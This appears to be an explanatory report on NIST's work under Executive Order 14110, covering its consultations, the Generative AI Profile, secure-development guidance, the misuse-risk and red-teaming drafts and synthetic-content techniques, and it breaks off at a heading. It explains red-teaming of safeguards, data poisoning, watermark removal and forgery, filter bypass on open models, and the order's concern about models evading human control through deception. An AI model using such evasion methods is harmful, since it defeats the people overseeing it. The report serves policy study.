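# NIST's assignments under Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence

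## What did the order ask of NIST, and how did NIST consult the public?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce. It develops measurement methods, technical standards and guidance, which companies can adopt or ignore. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set out a federal policy for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe and trustworthy. The order assigned work to departments across the federal government, including many technical tasks to NIST. NIST had to write guidance on generative AI, secure software and adversarial testing, and to work on AI-made content, global standards, privacy protection and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most of this work was due within 270 days. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

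NIST already had a guide to build on, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (identify the context and the risks), measure (test and assess the risks) and manage (choose and carry out responses). While preparing the framework, NIST described it as "intended for voluntary use" in a notice quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk. Most of NIST's assignments under the order were to produce more guidance of this kind.

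The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines AI red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with AI developers. Dedicated "red teams" usually do this testing, acting as an adversary would to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior and openings for misuse.

A dual-use foundation model, in the order's sense, is a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that learns from broad data and applies across many contexts. It must also show, or be easy to modify so that it shows, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human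 control through deception. A developer cannot escape the definition by adding safeguards, because a model counts even if its safeguards are meant to block the dangerous uses. (Since an executive order of September 29, 2026, federal documents call AI "super intelligence" (SI), as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), though some agencies still write "AI", as Giella found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).)

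### Voluntary guidance with some binding uses

Other parts of the order created duties based on NIST's guidance, although NIST itself cannot fine a company for ignoring it. Under section 4.2(a), the Secretary of Commerce had to require companies developing dual-use foundation models to report how those models performed in red-team tests based on that guidance. The Secretary had 90 days to impose the requirement, but NIST had 270 days to write the guidance. Until the guidance existed, companies were to report any red-teaming they had done on a set list of dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

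Under the order, what NIST wrote in the AI RMF could also become binding on critical infrastructure operators and federal agencies. Section 4.3(a) told the Department of Homeland Security to work the framework, as appropriate, into safety guidelines for those operators, and told White House officials to coordinate steps towards making the guidelines mandatory. Section 10.1(b) told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum risk-management practices for federal agencies, drawing partly on the AI RMF.

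The order provided no funding. Section 13(b) made all of it "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NIST had to do the work with whatever money Congress gave it. Under Section 13(c), the order created no right enforceable in court against the government, so an outsider could not use it to sue NIST over a missed deadline.

### The assignments and their dates

The order formally assigns every duty in the table below to the Secretary of Commerce. For some duties, it requires the Secretary to act through NIST's director. For synthetic content and global standards, it names only the Secretary, and NIST did the work on the Secretary's behalf. The deadlines run from October 30, 2023. Where a deadline depends on an earlier step, the date assumes that step took place on its last permitted day.

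| Section | Who is charged | What is due | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a)(i) | Secretary of Commerce, through NIST | Establish guidelines and best practices for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including a generative AI companion to the AI RMF and an AI companion to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework; launch an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities | 270 days | July 26, 2024 |
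| 4.1(a)(ii) | Secretary of Commerce, through NIST | Establish guidelines that enable developers to red-team AI, especially dual-use foundation models; help to ensure that testing environments are available | 270 days | July 26, 2024 |
| 4.4(b)(ii) | Secretary of Commerce, through NIST | Initiate an effort with industry on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids (gene synthesis) | 180 days | April 27, 2024 |
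| 4.5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Submit a report on standards and techniques for authenticating, labeling and detecting synthetic content | 240 days | June 26, 2024 |
| 4.5(b) | Secretary of Commerce, with OMB | Develop guidance on tools for authenticating content and detecting synthetic content | 180 days after the 4.5(a) report | December 23, 2024 |
| 9(b) | Secretary of Commerce, through NIST | Create guidelines for agencies on evaluating differential privacy | 365 days | October 29, 2024 |
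| 10.1(d)(i) | Secretary of Commerce, through NIST | Develop guidelines, tools and practices to help agencies apply OMB's minimum risk-management practices | 90 days after OMB's guidance, itself due in 150 days | June 26, 2024 |
| 11(b)(i) | Secretary of Commerce | Establish a plan for global engagement on AI standards | 270 days | July 26, 2024 |
| 11(b)(ii) | Secretary of Commerce | Submit a report to the President on priority actions under the plan | 180 days after the plan | January 22, 2025 |

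Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly modified. The report on it also had to cover ways to stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent. Differential privacy is a mathematical technique for sharing information about a group while provably limiting what anyone can learn about any one member. Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order, and screening means checking both the sequence and the customer before shipping.

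NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the agency's web page on the work, gives a shorter list of nine tasks, six of which have a 270-day deadline. The list leaves out the follow-on duties in 4.5(b) and 11(b)(ii) and the tools for federal agencies in 10.1(d)(i). NIST also had supporting roles in other departments' assignments, such as a playbook on AI in global development that the State Department and the US Agency for International Development were to publish.

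The table uses the order's own verbs, which vary in how much they required. NIST had to produce a document to "establish" or "create" guidelines, but it only had to start work to "launch" an initiative on benchmarks, and the benchmarks could come years later. The gene-synthesis duty was the least demanding, because NIST only had to "initiate an effort to engage" with industry on specifications for "possible use" by suppliers. A first round of meetings before April 27, 2024 would arguably have been enough.

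The wording "submit a report" sets a stricter deadline but makes compliance harder to check. The synthetic content report was to go to two White House officials, the OMB director and the national security adviser, and the order did not require anyone to publish it, so an outsider could not necessarily tell whether it had arrived on time. A count of deadlines met would treat all these duties alike, making performance look better than it was on some and worse on others.

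### The request for information

NIST opened its main consultation on December 19, 2023, seven weeks after the order, by releasing a request for information (RFI). An RFI is a public notice in which an agency asks for comments before it drafts guidance. The *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, published the RFI on December 21, and comments were due by February 2, 2024. In its announcement, NIST committed to using the responses to draft guidance and then releasing that guidance for public comment.

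The notice covered three subjects: section 4.1 of the order (managing the risks of generative AI, evaluating AI capabilities, and red-teaming), synthetic content, and global technical standards. NIST (2023) gave a long list of topics under each, many of which read as open questions about basic matters.

NIST asked whether the proper unit of analysis for red-teaming is a model, a whole system, or a system as deployed. A model that looks harmless alone may behave differently once a company connects it to a search engine or a payment system. NIST also asked what red-teaming fails to find, which other practices could fill the gaps, who should sit on a red team, and whether small organizations could afford one. On generative AI more broadly, it asked for criteria for defining "an error, incident, or negative impact", without which two companies' incident counts cannot be compared.

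On synthetic content, NIST asked how well labels survive when someone manipulates the file, how easily malign actors can get around them, and what changes when a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are widely available. On standards, NIST's questions included how it could tell whether its international engagement was having any effect.

NIST's list of evaluation topics went well beyond the order's examples. Section 4.1(a)(i)(C) mentions cybersecurity and biosecurity as areas where AI could cause harm. NIST added bias, accessibility, human rights, the performance of people and AI working together, and the risks of systems that can control physical equipment. The additions brought in a wider range of respondents, but they also meant that a small agency had more to review in the months left for the work.

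NIST limited submissions to 25 pages and said it was especially interested in specific, actionable information. It asked respondents to identify any AI-generated content. Because every comment would become part of the public record, NIST refused confidential material, so developers could not use the RFI to share unpublished test results privately.

NIST said it was handling the assignments on cybersecurity and privacy, gene synthesis, and tools for federal agencies separately from the notice. For example, it held a virtual workshop on the secure software companion on January 17, 2024.

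The comment period ran for 43 days from publication, across Christmas and New Year. On January 9, twelve trade associations, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Business Roundtable and TechNet, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, to ask for at least 60 more days. They argued that the questions were too complex for the time allowed and that the holidays would reduce the number of informed responses. NIST refused, according to the Chamber's eventual response, *240202 Comments RFI Artificial Intelligence NIST* (2024), which warned that haste could produce "sloppy and ill-informed policy developments".

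The complaint was fair, but sixty more days would have moved the comment deadline to April 2, leaving NIST less than four months to read the comments, write drafts, consult on them and publish final versions by July 26. The order set the July deadline, and NIST had no power to change it.

### What the respondents argued

NIST's list of responses has 242 numbered entries, and one company appears twice. The respondents include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, a nurses' union, Greenpeace USA, 20 states that responded jointly, and many private individuals, some anonymous. Twelve entries are dated after the deadline. NIST had warned that it might not consider late submissions, but it listed these with the rest.

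Red-teaming drew some of the most useful comments, partly because organizations with different interests agreed about its limits. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) said that red-teaming alone does not sufficiently measure risk, because it shows that a model can produce something harmful but not how likely or severe the harm would be. Apollo Research, a start-up that tests AI systems for deception, made the same distinction by defining red-teaming as demonstrating that a capability exists and benchmarking as estimating how often a behavior occurs across a given range of inputs. Apollo asked NIST to standardize such terms, since few authoritative definitions existed. If both are right, the red-team results that companies had to report under section 4.2 could reveal dangers but not establish that a model was safe.

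OpenAI's alternative was to measure how much a model adds to existing risk. It described its own trial on biological threats, in which all participants, biology experts and students, could use the internet and other existing resources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 helped at most mildly, and the effect was too small to be conclusive. The comparison is sensible because much dangerous information is already available online. OpenAI acknowledged that such trials are expensive and that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would significantly increase real-world danger.

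OpenAI wanted evaluations designed in close cooperation with AI experts, who know how to draw out everything a model can do. Apollo put more emphasis on independence. It wanted red-teamers who are not employed by the developer or otherwise beholden to it, and who keep their methods private. It argued that developers who know the tests may, consciously or unconsciously, build a model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. It cited the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which investigators found that Boeing had in effect been left to do much of its own safety assurance.

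Apollo's proposal does not fit easily with the order's definition of red-teaming, in which testers often collaborate with developers. The two are compatible if outside testers get deep access to a model without sharing their tests. But a company has to agree to that arrangement, and NIST could only recommend it.

In *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments*, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford made the most detailed proposals for how strict the guidance should be. They wanted developers of dual-use foundation models to publish safety policies, submit to outside scrutiny and decide in advance which test results would rule out a release. They also wanted numerical limits on risk. For example, a developer might commit to deploying a model only if it raises the chance of a biological attack on US soil by no more than 0.1%. Their precedent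 was nuclear power, where operators follow detailed rules and must also keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below one in 100,000 per year.

A nuclear operator, though, can draw on decades of data about how reactors fail, while Schuett and colleagues conceded that methods for estimating AI risk were still under development. A threshold of 0.1% does little good if nobody can measure whether a model is above or below it. In its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, cited a letter to NIST from the House science committee and argued that AI safety methods are contested and lack scientific validity. In its view, NIST's first job was to build agreement on methods that are empirically sound and protect people's rights.

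The trade bodies worried instead that NIST would write one rule for everybody. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for guidance that varies with the sector, the use and the size of the firm, takes account of existing law, and adds to the AI RMF instead of competing with it. It also asked how far a company that buys AI instead of building it can rely on the vendor's red-teaming. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asked NIST to clarify how its work under the order overlapped with its existing AI work.

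Like the Chamber, Schuett and colleagues wanted burdens to be proportionate to a model's impact, and they proposed using the computing power used in training as a rough proxy for that impact. They differed from the Chamber mainly over how much to ask of the few developers with the highest-impact models.

OpenAI acknowledged that the tools it was adopting to identify synthetic content had limits. A watermark, a hidden signal in an image or recording, may not survive cropping or resizing. Metadata recording where a file came from is easy to remove, and social media platforms commonly stripped it by default. Detection software sometimes misses synthetic content and sometimes flags authentic content, and someone determined to deceive can use a model that adds no watermark. OpenAI concluded that platforms and browsers would have to cooperate, and the Chamber also held that developers could not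 solve the problem alone.

The Center for Health Security, a research center at Johns Hopkins University, drew a different conclusion from the short timetable than the Chamber did. It advised NIST to spend the time it had on the worst dangers first, starting with high-consequence biological risks. The advice was practical but hard for NIST to follow in full, because the order set the same deadline for the generative AI companion, the red-teaming guidelines and the standards plan.

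### The second consultation

NIST released four drafts on April 29, 2024: a generative AI profile of the AI RMF, secure development practices for generative AI and dual-use foundation models, an overview of technical approaches to synthetic content, and a plan for global engagement on AI standards. It published a formal notice in the *Federal Register* on May 7, with comments due by June 2. NIST (2024) said in the notice that responses to the RFI had informed three of the drafts and that the January workshop had informed the one on secure development practices. It did not link particular passages there to individual commenters such as OpenAI or the Chamber.

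This round was shorter than the first, lasting 34 days from the release of the drafts and 26 from the notice. It was also easier to answer, because people could now object to specific wording. None of the four drafts was devoted to red-teaming, though NIST had asked some of its most basic questions about that subject. When comments closed, NIST had 24 days until the synthetic content report was due at the White House and 54 days until the July 26 deadline.

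## What guidance did NIST write on generative AI, secure software and red-teaming?

On July 26, 2024, NIST published final versions of the two companion guides that section 4.1 of the order required, one on generative AI and one on secure software. It released its red-teaming guidance the same day, only as an initial public draft, within a longer document on the misuse of powerful models. NIST had started its programs for evaluating AI that spring.

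### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), applies NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) to generative AI. NIST's review board approved it on July 25, and NIST released it the next day, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024).

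The Profile covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and NIST suggested sorting them into three groups. The first is malfunctions of the model, which include confabulation, dangerous or hateful content, harmful bias, and unvetted components from outside suppliers. The second is misuse, which includes hacking, disinformation, abusive sexual imagery, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST also put unhealthy reliance on AI in this group. The third is effects on society as a whole, which include environmental damage and copyright infringement. Privacy risks fall into all three groups.

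NIST covered only risks supported by evidence in mid-2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. On biological weapons, for example, it cited research that found the language models of the time gave an attacker little more help than a search engine.

Most of the Profile consists of tables of suggested actions, each with a code. For example, GV-1.3-002 is the second action under Govern 1.3, a subcategory of the AI RMF's govern function. Codes for the other three functions, map, measure and manage, begin with MP, MS and MG. The tables also list the risks that each action addresses.

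The final version lists just over 200 actions: 58 under govern, 39 under map, 72 under measure and the rest under manage. The draft released three months earlier, in April 2024, had more than 400. NIST also redefined two of the risks. The draft grouped toxic content with bias, while the final version groups hateful content with dangerous and violent content.

The coverage is uneven because NIST drew on a public working group that it had limited to four topics: governance, content provenance (records of where content came from and who changed it), testing before release, and disclosure of incidents. Provenance therefore appears even under a heading about experiments on human subjects, while only four of the 169 actions under govern, map and measure list environmental impacts as a risk.

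Confabulation illustrates how the tables work. Often called hallucination, it is confident but false output. A language model predicts the next word from statistical patterns in its training data, and the most likely words are sometimes untrue. NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

A hospital planning to use such a summarizer could start with GV-1.3-002, which recommends setting minimum performance thresholds and considering them when deciding whether to deploy. MS-2.5-001 advises against drawing conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests, so a dozen good summaries would not be enough. MS-2.5-003 recommends checking the sources and citations in the output before and after release. MS-4.2-002 recommends testing in real working conditions, which may reveal problems that a controlled test misses.

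The hospital would still not know what error rate to accept, how many summaries to check or who should judge them. It could also miss useful advice if it searched the tables for confabulation, because none of the 39 map actions lists that risk. MP-2.3-001, on comparing output with known facts, and MP-2.3-003, on fact-checking, are both clearly relevant, but NIST listed them only under information integrity, its category for misinformation and disinformation.

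The objections that the Profile is too long and too general therefore have some merit. NIST did not rank the actions, so the Profile gives writing terms of service the same weight as building a statistical model of measurement error. NIST explained in the Profile that not every action applies to every organization and that each should choose according to its role and circumstances. It also acknowledged the "generally immature state" of AI measurement, which limited how specific it could be. This is a reasonable defense for a voluntary guide meant for every industry, but small organizations need the most help with the choices that NIST left open.

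### The secure software profile

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework is a general set of practices for writing software with fewer vulnerabilities. Its four groups of practices cover preparing the organization, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. The AI companion, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A), keeps this structure and adds tasks specific to AI models.

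Ordinary secure development protects source code from theft and tampering. A model's behavior also depends on its training data and weights, so NIST extended the protection to both. It recommended storing weights separately from training data and giving access only to people who need it. Where the risk justifies it, NIST also recommended measures such as encryption or requiring several people to approve access.

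NIST also added a practice on checking data before use. NIST recommends that developers look for signs of poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to change how the model behaves, and record where the data came from when they know it. They should also include adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool the model, in training and testing.

SP 800-218A is easier to act on than the Generative AI Profile because NIST rated each task high, medium or low priority and separated what developers should do from what they should only consider. But its scope is narrower. It covers building models and integrating them into other software, but not running the finished system, so a company whose chatbot leaks customer records because it was badly configured would need other guidance.

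### Evaluation programs and test software

NIST launched two programs for the evaluation initiative in spring 2024. NIST GenAI, announced on April 29, began with a contest on text. Some teams submitted systems that wrote summaries, and others submitted detectors to distinguish those summaries from human-written ones. The contest measured how reliably the detectors worked and how often they misclassified generated summaries as human-written.

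The other program, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), followed in May. It used model testing, red-teaming and field tests to study what happens when people use an AI system. The pilot covered everyday uses, including a meal planner and a television chatbot that had to avoid spoilers.

Neither program focused on cybersecurity or biosecurity, which the order had singled out. The US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, addressed these areas more directly in November 2024, when it and its British counterpart published tests of an Anthropic model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software engineering.

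NIST has continued to build evaluations. In July 2026 it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data can prevent the common problem of models scoring well because the test questions were in their training data.

The order also asked NIST to help make testing environments available. On July 26, 2024, NIST released Dioptra, free software for measuring how much an attack reduces a model's performance. For example, a user can train a model on clean data and again on poisoned data, then compare the accuracy of the two versions. Action MS-2.3-004 in the Generative AI Profile recommends Dioptra. The software is not designed to test whether a model could help someone attack others.

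### The draft on misuse risk

NIST responded to the red-teaming assignment with the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), or NIST AI 800-1. The document covers deliberate misuse as a whole, and red-teaming is only one of its practices. The order gave grounds for this broader scope, because the same assignment included guidelines on "assessing and managing" the safety of dual-use foundation models.

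The draft is mainly for the companies that first develop a model. It does not cover bias, hallucination and some other dangers to the public. The institute set out seven objectives. For each, it gave practices for meeting the objective, recommendations for carrying out those practices, and a list of documents that could show what a company had done. The institute revised the draft in January 2025.

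| Objective | Main practices, July 2024 | Notable change, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anticipate misuse | List who might misuse the model and how; assess the harm; estimate capabilities from similar models | The capability estimate comes first |
| 2. Plan | Set a level of unacceptable risk; write a roadmap for managing risk | Developers match capabilities to safeguards instead of setting a risk level |
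| 3. Prevent theft | Assess the risk of theft; compare misuse risk with the company's tolerance before development; maintain security | The objective covers all unauthorized access, but only "if necessary" |
| 4. Measure risk | Test relevant capabilities; use red teams against safeguards | Testing takes place during training as well as after it |
| 5. Manage risk before release | Assess how a release affects risk; add proportionate safeguards; release only if risk is adequately managed | The options are to modify or delay a release, with no mention of canceling it |
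| 6. Respond after release | Monitor misuse; respond to incidents; protect staff who report problems; promise not to sue good-faith researchers; pay bounties for flaws | Reporting channels are open to the public too |
| 7. Be transparent | Publish regular reports; disclose risk-management practices | Reports can follow companies' existing public safety commitments |

The change to objective 2 was the most important. In its July draft, the institute recommended that developers define a risk threshold for each type of misuse. Schuett and colleagues had asked for such limits in the first consultation, but the draft let each company choose its own. The January version dropped the separate practice of deciding how much risk is too much, though it still mentions a company's risk tolerance and calls for concrete steps if safeguards prove inadequate.

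NIST kept its advice that developers who rely on a model's confidentiality to prevent misuse should adjust or stop development until they have the risk of unauthorized access under control.

### How the draft handles red-teaming

NIST recommended red-teaming to find out whether an attacker could get around a model's safeguards. If capable testers try hard and fail, an attacker with similar resources will probably fail too. That conclusion is less reliable the more the testers differ from the attacker, and most of the recommendations aim to reduce that difference.

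A developer should set the red team's goal in advance and reward success. The testers should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. If they have less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving them extra access or dividing a hard task into parts. The developer should also consider every level of access an attacker might have, from sending queries over the internet to having the model's weights. In the July draft, the institute also recommended stating how long the results are expected to remain valid, because attackers can learn from tricks published later.

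Some tests, such as asking a red team to make a biological weapon, are too dangerous to run, so the team works on a safer substitute, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute called a proxy task. The January 2025 revision of its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* specifies that a proxy should be at least as easy as causing the real harm. If the proxy were harder, the team might fail at it even though the model was dangerous.

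The revision also addresses NIST's earlier question of whether to test a model or a whole system. It suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a finished product.

However, the institute moved away from what Apollo Research had wanted on independence. In July it recommended relying on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent" of the developer. In January it made independence one factor to consider when choosing a team, along with expertise and diversity of perspectives.

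### What the draft meant for company reports

The red-teaming guidance also affected companies, because section 4.2(a)(i)(C) of the order tied their reports on red-team results to it. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other criteria, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

The interim list of dangers, which also included the use of software to influence "real or virtual events", was a weak fallback because a company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no results to report on that subject.

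The order referred to the "development" of guidance and did not say whether a public draft was enough to end the fallback. A company could not easily treat the July text as settled while the institute was still taking comments on it. A final version would have settled the text, but companies following it could still have reported results that the government could not compare, because the practices explain how to organize a red team and what to record without prescribing particular tests or a passing score.

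### Criticism and the January 2025 revision

SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, said the July draft did not sufficiently recognize how hard it is to measure misuse risk. It asked the institute to give technical guidance where it could and to label other practices "aspirational". It also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

In January the institute conceded that current science might not allow developers to meet every objective in full, in which case the practices might only help them make progress. It also said that implementation could vary with a developer's size and resources. It added an appendix on measurement and two that apply the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyberattacks. These changes met part of SIIA's complaint, but the institute did not label individual practices as SIIA had asked.

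The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, asked the institute in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, address misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents, and include a way to report incidents. The January draft has a practice on sharing verified reports of misuse in a standard format, but its list of seven main challenges does not include networks of agents.

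Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, could not follow some of the July practices as written, because they cannot recall the weights or monitor how people use them once they are public. The institute recognized this at the time and advised these developers to look for other ways to spot misuse and to apply what they learned to later releases.

In January the institute gave more attention to other organizations in the supply chain. For example, websites that host models could adopt terms of service against misuse and report evidence of it. The institute also limited the guidelines to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. The July draft had asked developers to compare a model with other available tools, but making marginal risk the stated scope helps developers whose open models add little to what people can already download. The institute still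 suggested offering a model through a controlled interface before releasing its weights.

The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stronger AI safety rules, also praised the supply-chain guidance. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) welcomed the clearer statement of scope but pointed out that the guidelines do not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination.

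NIST invited comments on the revised draft of *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* until March 15, 2025. It does not appear to have issued a final version, and the January draft is the latest available. President Trump revoked the order five days after the draft's release, but the institute had also based the document on the National AI Initiative Act and an October 2024 national security memorandum.

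### The November 2026 drafts

NIST returned to both attacks on AI and the measurement of misuse in November 2026. On November 9 it released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026). The draft builds on an earlier NIST series and classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), it concentrates on agentic systems, which can take actions as well as produce text, and includes a new index of attacks on them. A shared vocabulary like this would help red teams describe their findings consistently, as Apollo had asked in 2024. Comments are due by December 18.

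NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft released on November 24 by the AI Safety Institute's successor, covers how to measure uplift, the extra ability that AI gives its users. OpenAI had recommended such measurements in 2024, and the January 2025 draft's focus on marginal risk depends on them. NIST is accepting comments on the new draft through February 22, 2027.

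## What did NIST deliver on synthetic content, global standards, privacy and gene synthesis?

NIST published its plan for global AI standards on July 26, 2024, alongside its guides on generative AI and secure software. The plan is addressed to governments and standards bodies as much as to companies. NIST's overview of synthetic content followed on November 20 and mainly explains what the available techniques can and cannot do.

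NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, 2024) covers techniques for showing where digital content came from and whether AI made it. Some use metadata or watermarks to record the content's origin when a person or program creates or edits it. Others examine the content afterwards for signs of AI.

### Provenance metadata

Metadata is information about a file, such as when someone took a photo and which software edited it. Anyone who can edit a file can usually edit its metadata, but a digital signature makes such tampering detectable. The camera or editing program computes the signature from the content and its metadata, using a private key. The recipient checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has since changed a pixel or a date. A trusted third party, called a certificate authority, vouches that the key belongs to the named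 signer. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a specification for signing images, audio and video this way.

A valid signature proves who made a claim about a file, but not that the claim is true. A camera can sign a photo that its own software has already altered with AI. Cameras usually work offline and have to store their signing keys internally, so a thief might extract a key and use it to sign fakes.

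Metadata also gets lost when someone copies text into another document. Some platforms strip it from uploads, which OpenAI had raised as a problem, but they often have a good reason, because metadata can reveal where and when a photographer was working. NIST warned that such leaks could in extreme cases enable human rights abuses.

A recipient can recover lost metadata if someone has saved a copy in an outside database. Software computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and looks it up in the database. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, while a perceptual hash stays similar after cropping or compression but sometimes matches the wrong image. In 2024 no such databases existed on a wide scale.

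Some outside experts have criticized C2PA as insecure or too complex. NIST noted that the main evaluation so far was the coalition's own study of possible harms, which did not measure how well the system works. It suggested further threat analysis and red-teaming.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when metadata is lost. Some watermarks are visible, like the logo across a stock photo. Covert watermarks are small changes that software can detect but people are unlikely to notice.

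One method of watermarking text changes how a language model chooses each word. A formula applied to the preceding words sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model favors the green words. The detector repeats the sorting and counts the green words. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, ordinary writing of 200 words would contain about 100 green words, give or take 7, so a count of 140 would be strong evidence of a watermark. In a 20-word message, 14 green words is the same proportion, but ordinary writing would contain at least 14 about 6% of the time.

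Short texts are hard to watermark. In one experiment NIST cited, repeated paraphrasing by another model cut detection to 20% for passages of about 225 words. In more practical conditions, paraphrasing only slightly reduced detection in passages longer than about 400 words. Text watermarks also fail where there is only one sensible answer, as with "1 + 1 =", because the model has no choice of words to hide a signal in.

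Images have more room for a hidden signal, but researchers have proved that adding noise to an image and then cleaning it up can remove any watermark that keeps the image close to its original pixels. The proof does not cover watermarks built into the generation process. Researchers have removed one of those too, though they needed extensive access to its detector or a large set of watermarked images.

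Attackers can also forge watermarks. In one study, researchers used their own model to write text that detectors attributed to a different, watermarked model 80% of the time. A simpler attack is to insert a few offensive words into a model's watermarked text. The watermark remains, so the developer appears responsible for the result.

Developers have to decide who can run the detector. If they publish it, anyone can check content, but attackers can also keep adjusting a fake until it passes. If they keep it private, users have to trust the developer and may need a different service for each company's models. Neither choice helps much with a model whose code is public, because users can usually turn the watermarking off.

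### Detection

Detectors look for unintended traces of AI generation, such as shadows that do not match the light, odd pixel patterns or unusually predictable wording. They can work without the creator's cooperation, so they are useful against people who avoid watermarks and metadata.

Detectors of AI-generated content often do badly on content from generators missing from their training data. In two studies NIST cited, from 2022 and 2023, image detectors were right 50% to 70% of the time on images from unfamiliar generators. Accuracy for video ranged from 62% to 99%, depending on the detector and the test. Text detectors did little better than chance on short passages, and they wrongly flagged English writing as AI-generated more often when the author was not a native speaker. These results are two to four years old and are a poor guide to current accuracy, because both generators and detectors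 have changed since.

A detector can also score well in tests and still mislead its users when synthetic content is rare.

For example, a newspaper's picture desk might receive 1,000 images, of which 10 are synthetic. If its detector catches 90% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 5% of real ones, it will flag 9 of the synthetic images and about 50 of the 990 real ones. Only 9 of those roughly 59 flags, or about 15%, are correct, even though the detector classified about 95% of all the images correctly.

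False alarms can do serious damage. Students, for example, have faced false accusations of cheating because of text detectors. Some researchers therefore set the false alarm rate very low, such as 0.01%, and report how much synthetic content the detector still catches.

People also do not always interpret labels as intended. NIST cited research in which people trusted honest media less when it carried an incomplete provenance record than when it carried none. If that effect is common, a provenance system that works only some of the time could be worse than no system.

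NIST concluded that none of these techniques is a comprehensive solution. It suggested combining them, for example by putting a durable watermark in an image and attaching signed metadata for recipients who get the file intact. Such combinations should help most with content that people share without meaning to deceive, but they offer less protection against the determined deceivers OpenAI had warned about in the first consultation.

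### Sexual abuse imagery

Labels do little to reduce the harm from AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, because the victim suffers whether or not the image is labeled as AI-generated. Offenders might also label photographs of real abuse as AI-generated to discourage an investigation.

NIST therefore looked at several points where developers can intervene, beginning with the training data. LAION-5B, a widely used collection of images and captions, contained real child abuse images even though its developers had tried to filter out harmful content. Even if developers removed every such image, a model may still generate abuse images by combining what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from adult sexual content. Developers can also block abusive prompts and screen generated images before users see them. Both kinds of filter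 make mistakes, and people who run an open model on their own computers can often bypass them.

Once reviewers have confirmed that an image is abusive, organizations can share its hash so that other platforms recognize copies. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children has started including AI-generated material in its hash database. For intimate images of adults, hash sharing depends mainly on victims reporting the images through services such as StopNCII.org, because the image alone rarely shows whether the person consented.

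Testing whether a model can produce child abuse imagery is legally difficult because a red team that succeeds may have broken the law, and companies had no immunity for such tests when NIST was writing. NIST suggested testing separately whether the model can produce adult sexual content, whether it can produce realistic images of children, and how well it combines other concepts. Researchers had not yet established how far developers can rely on these results to infer whether a model can produce child abuse imagery.

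### The White House report and the follow-up guidance

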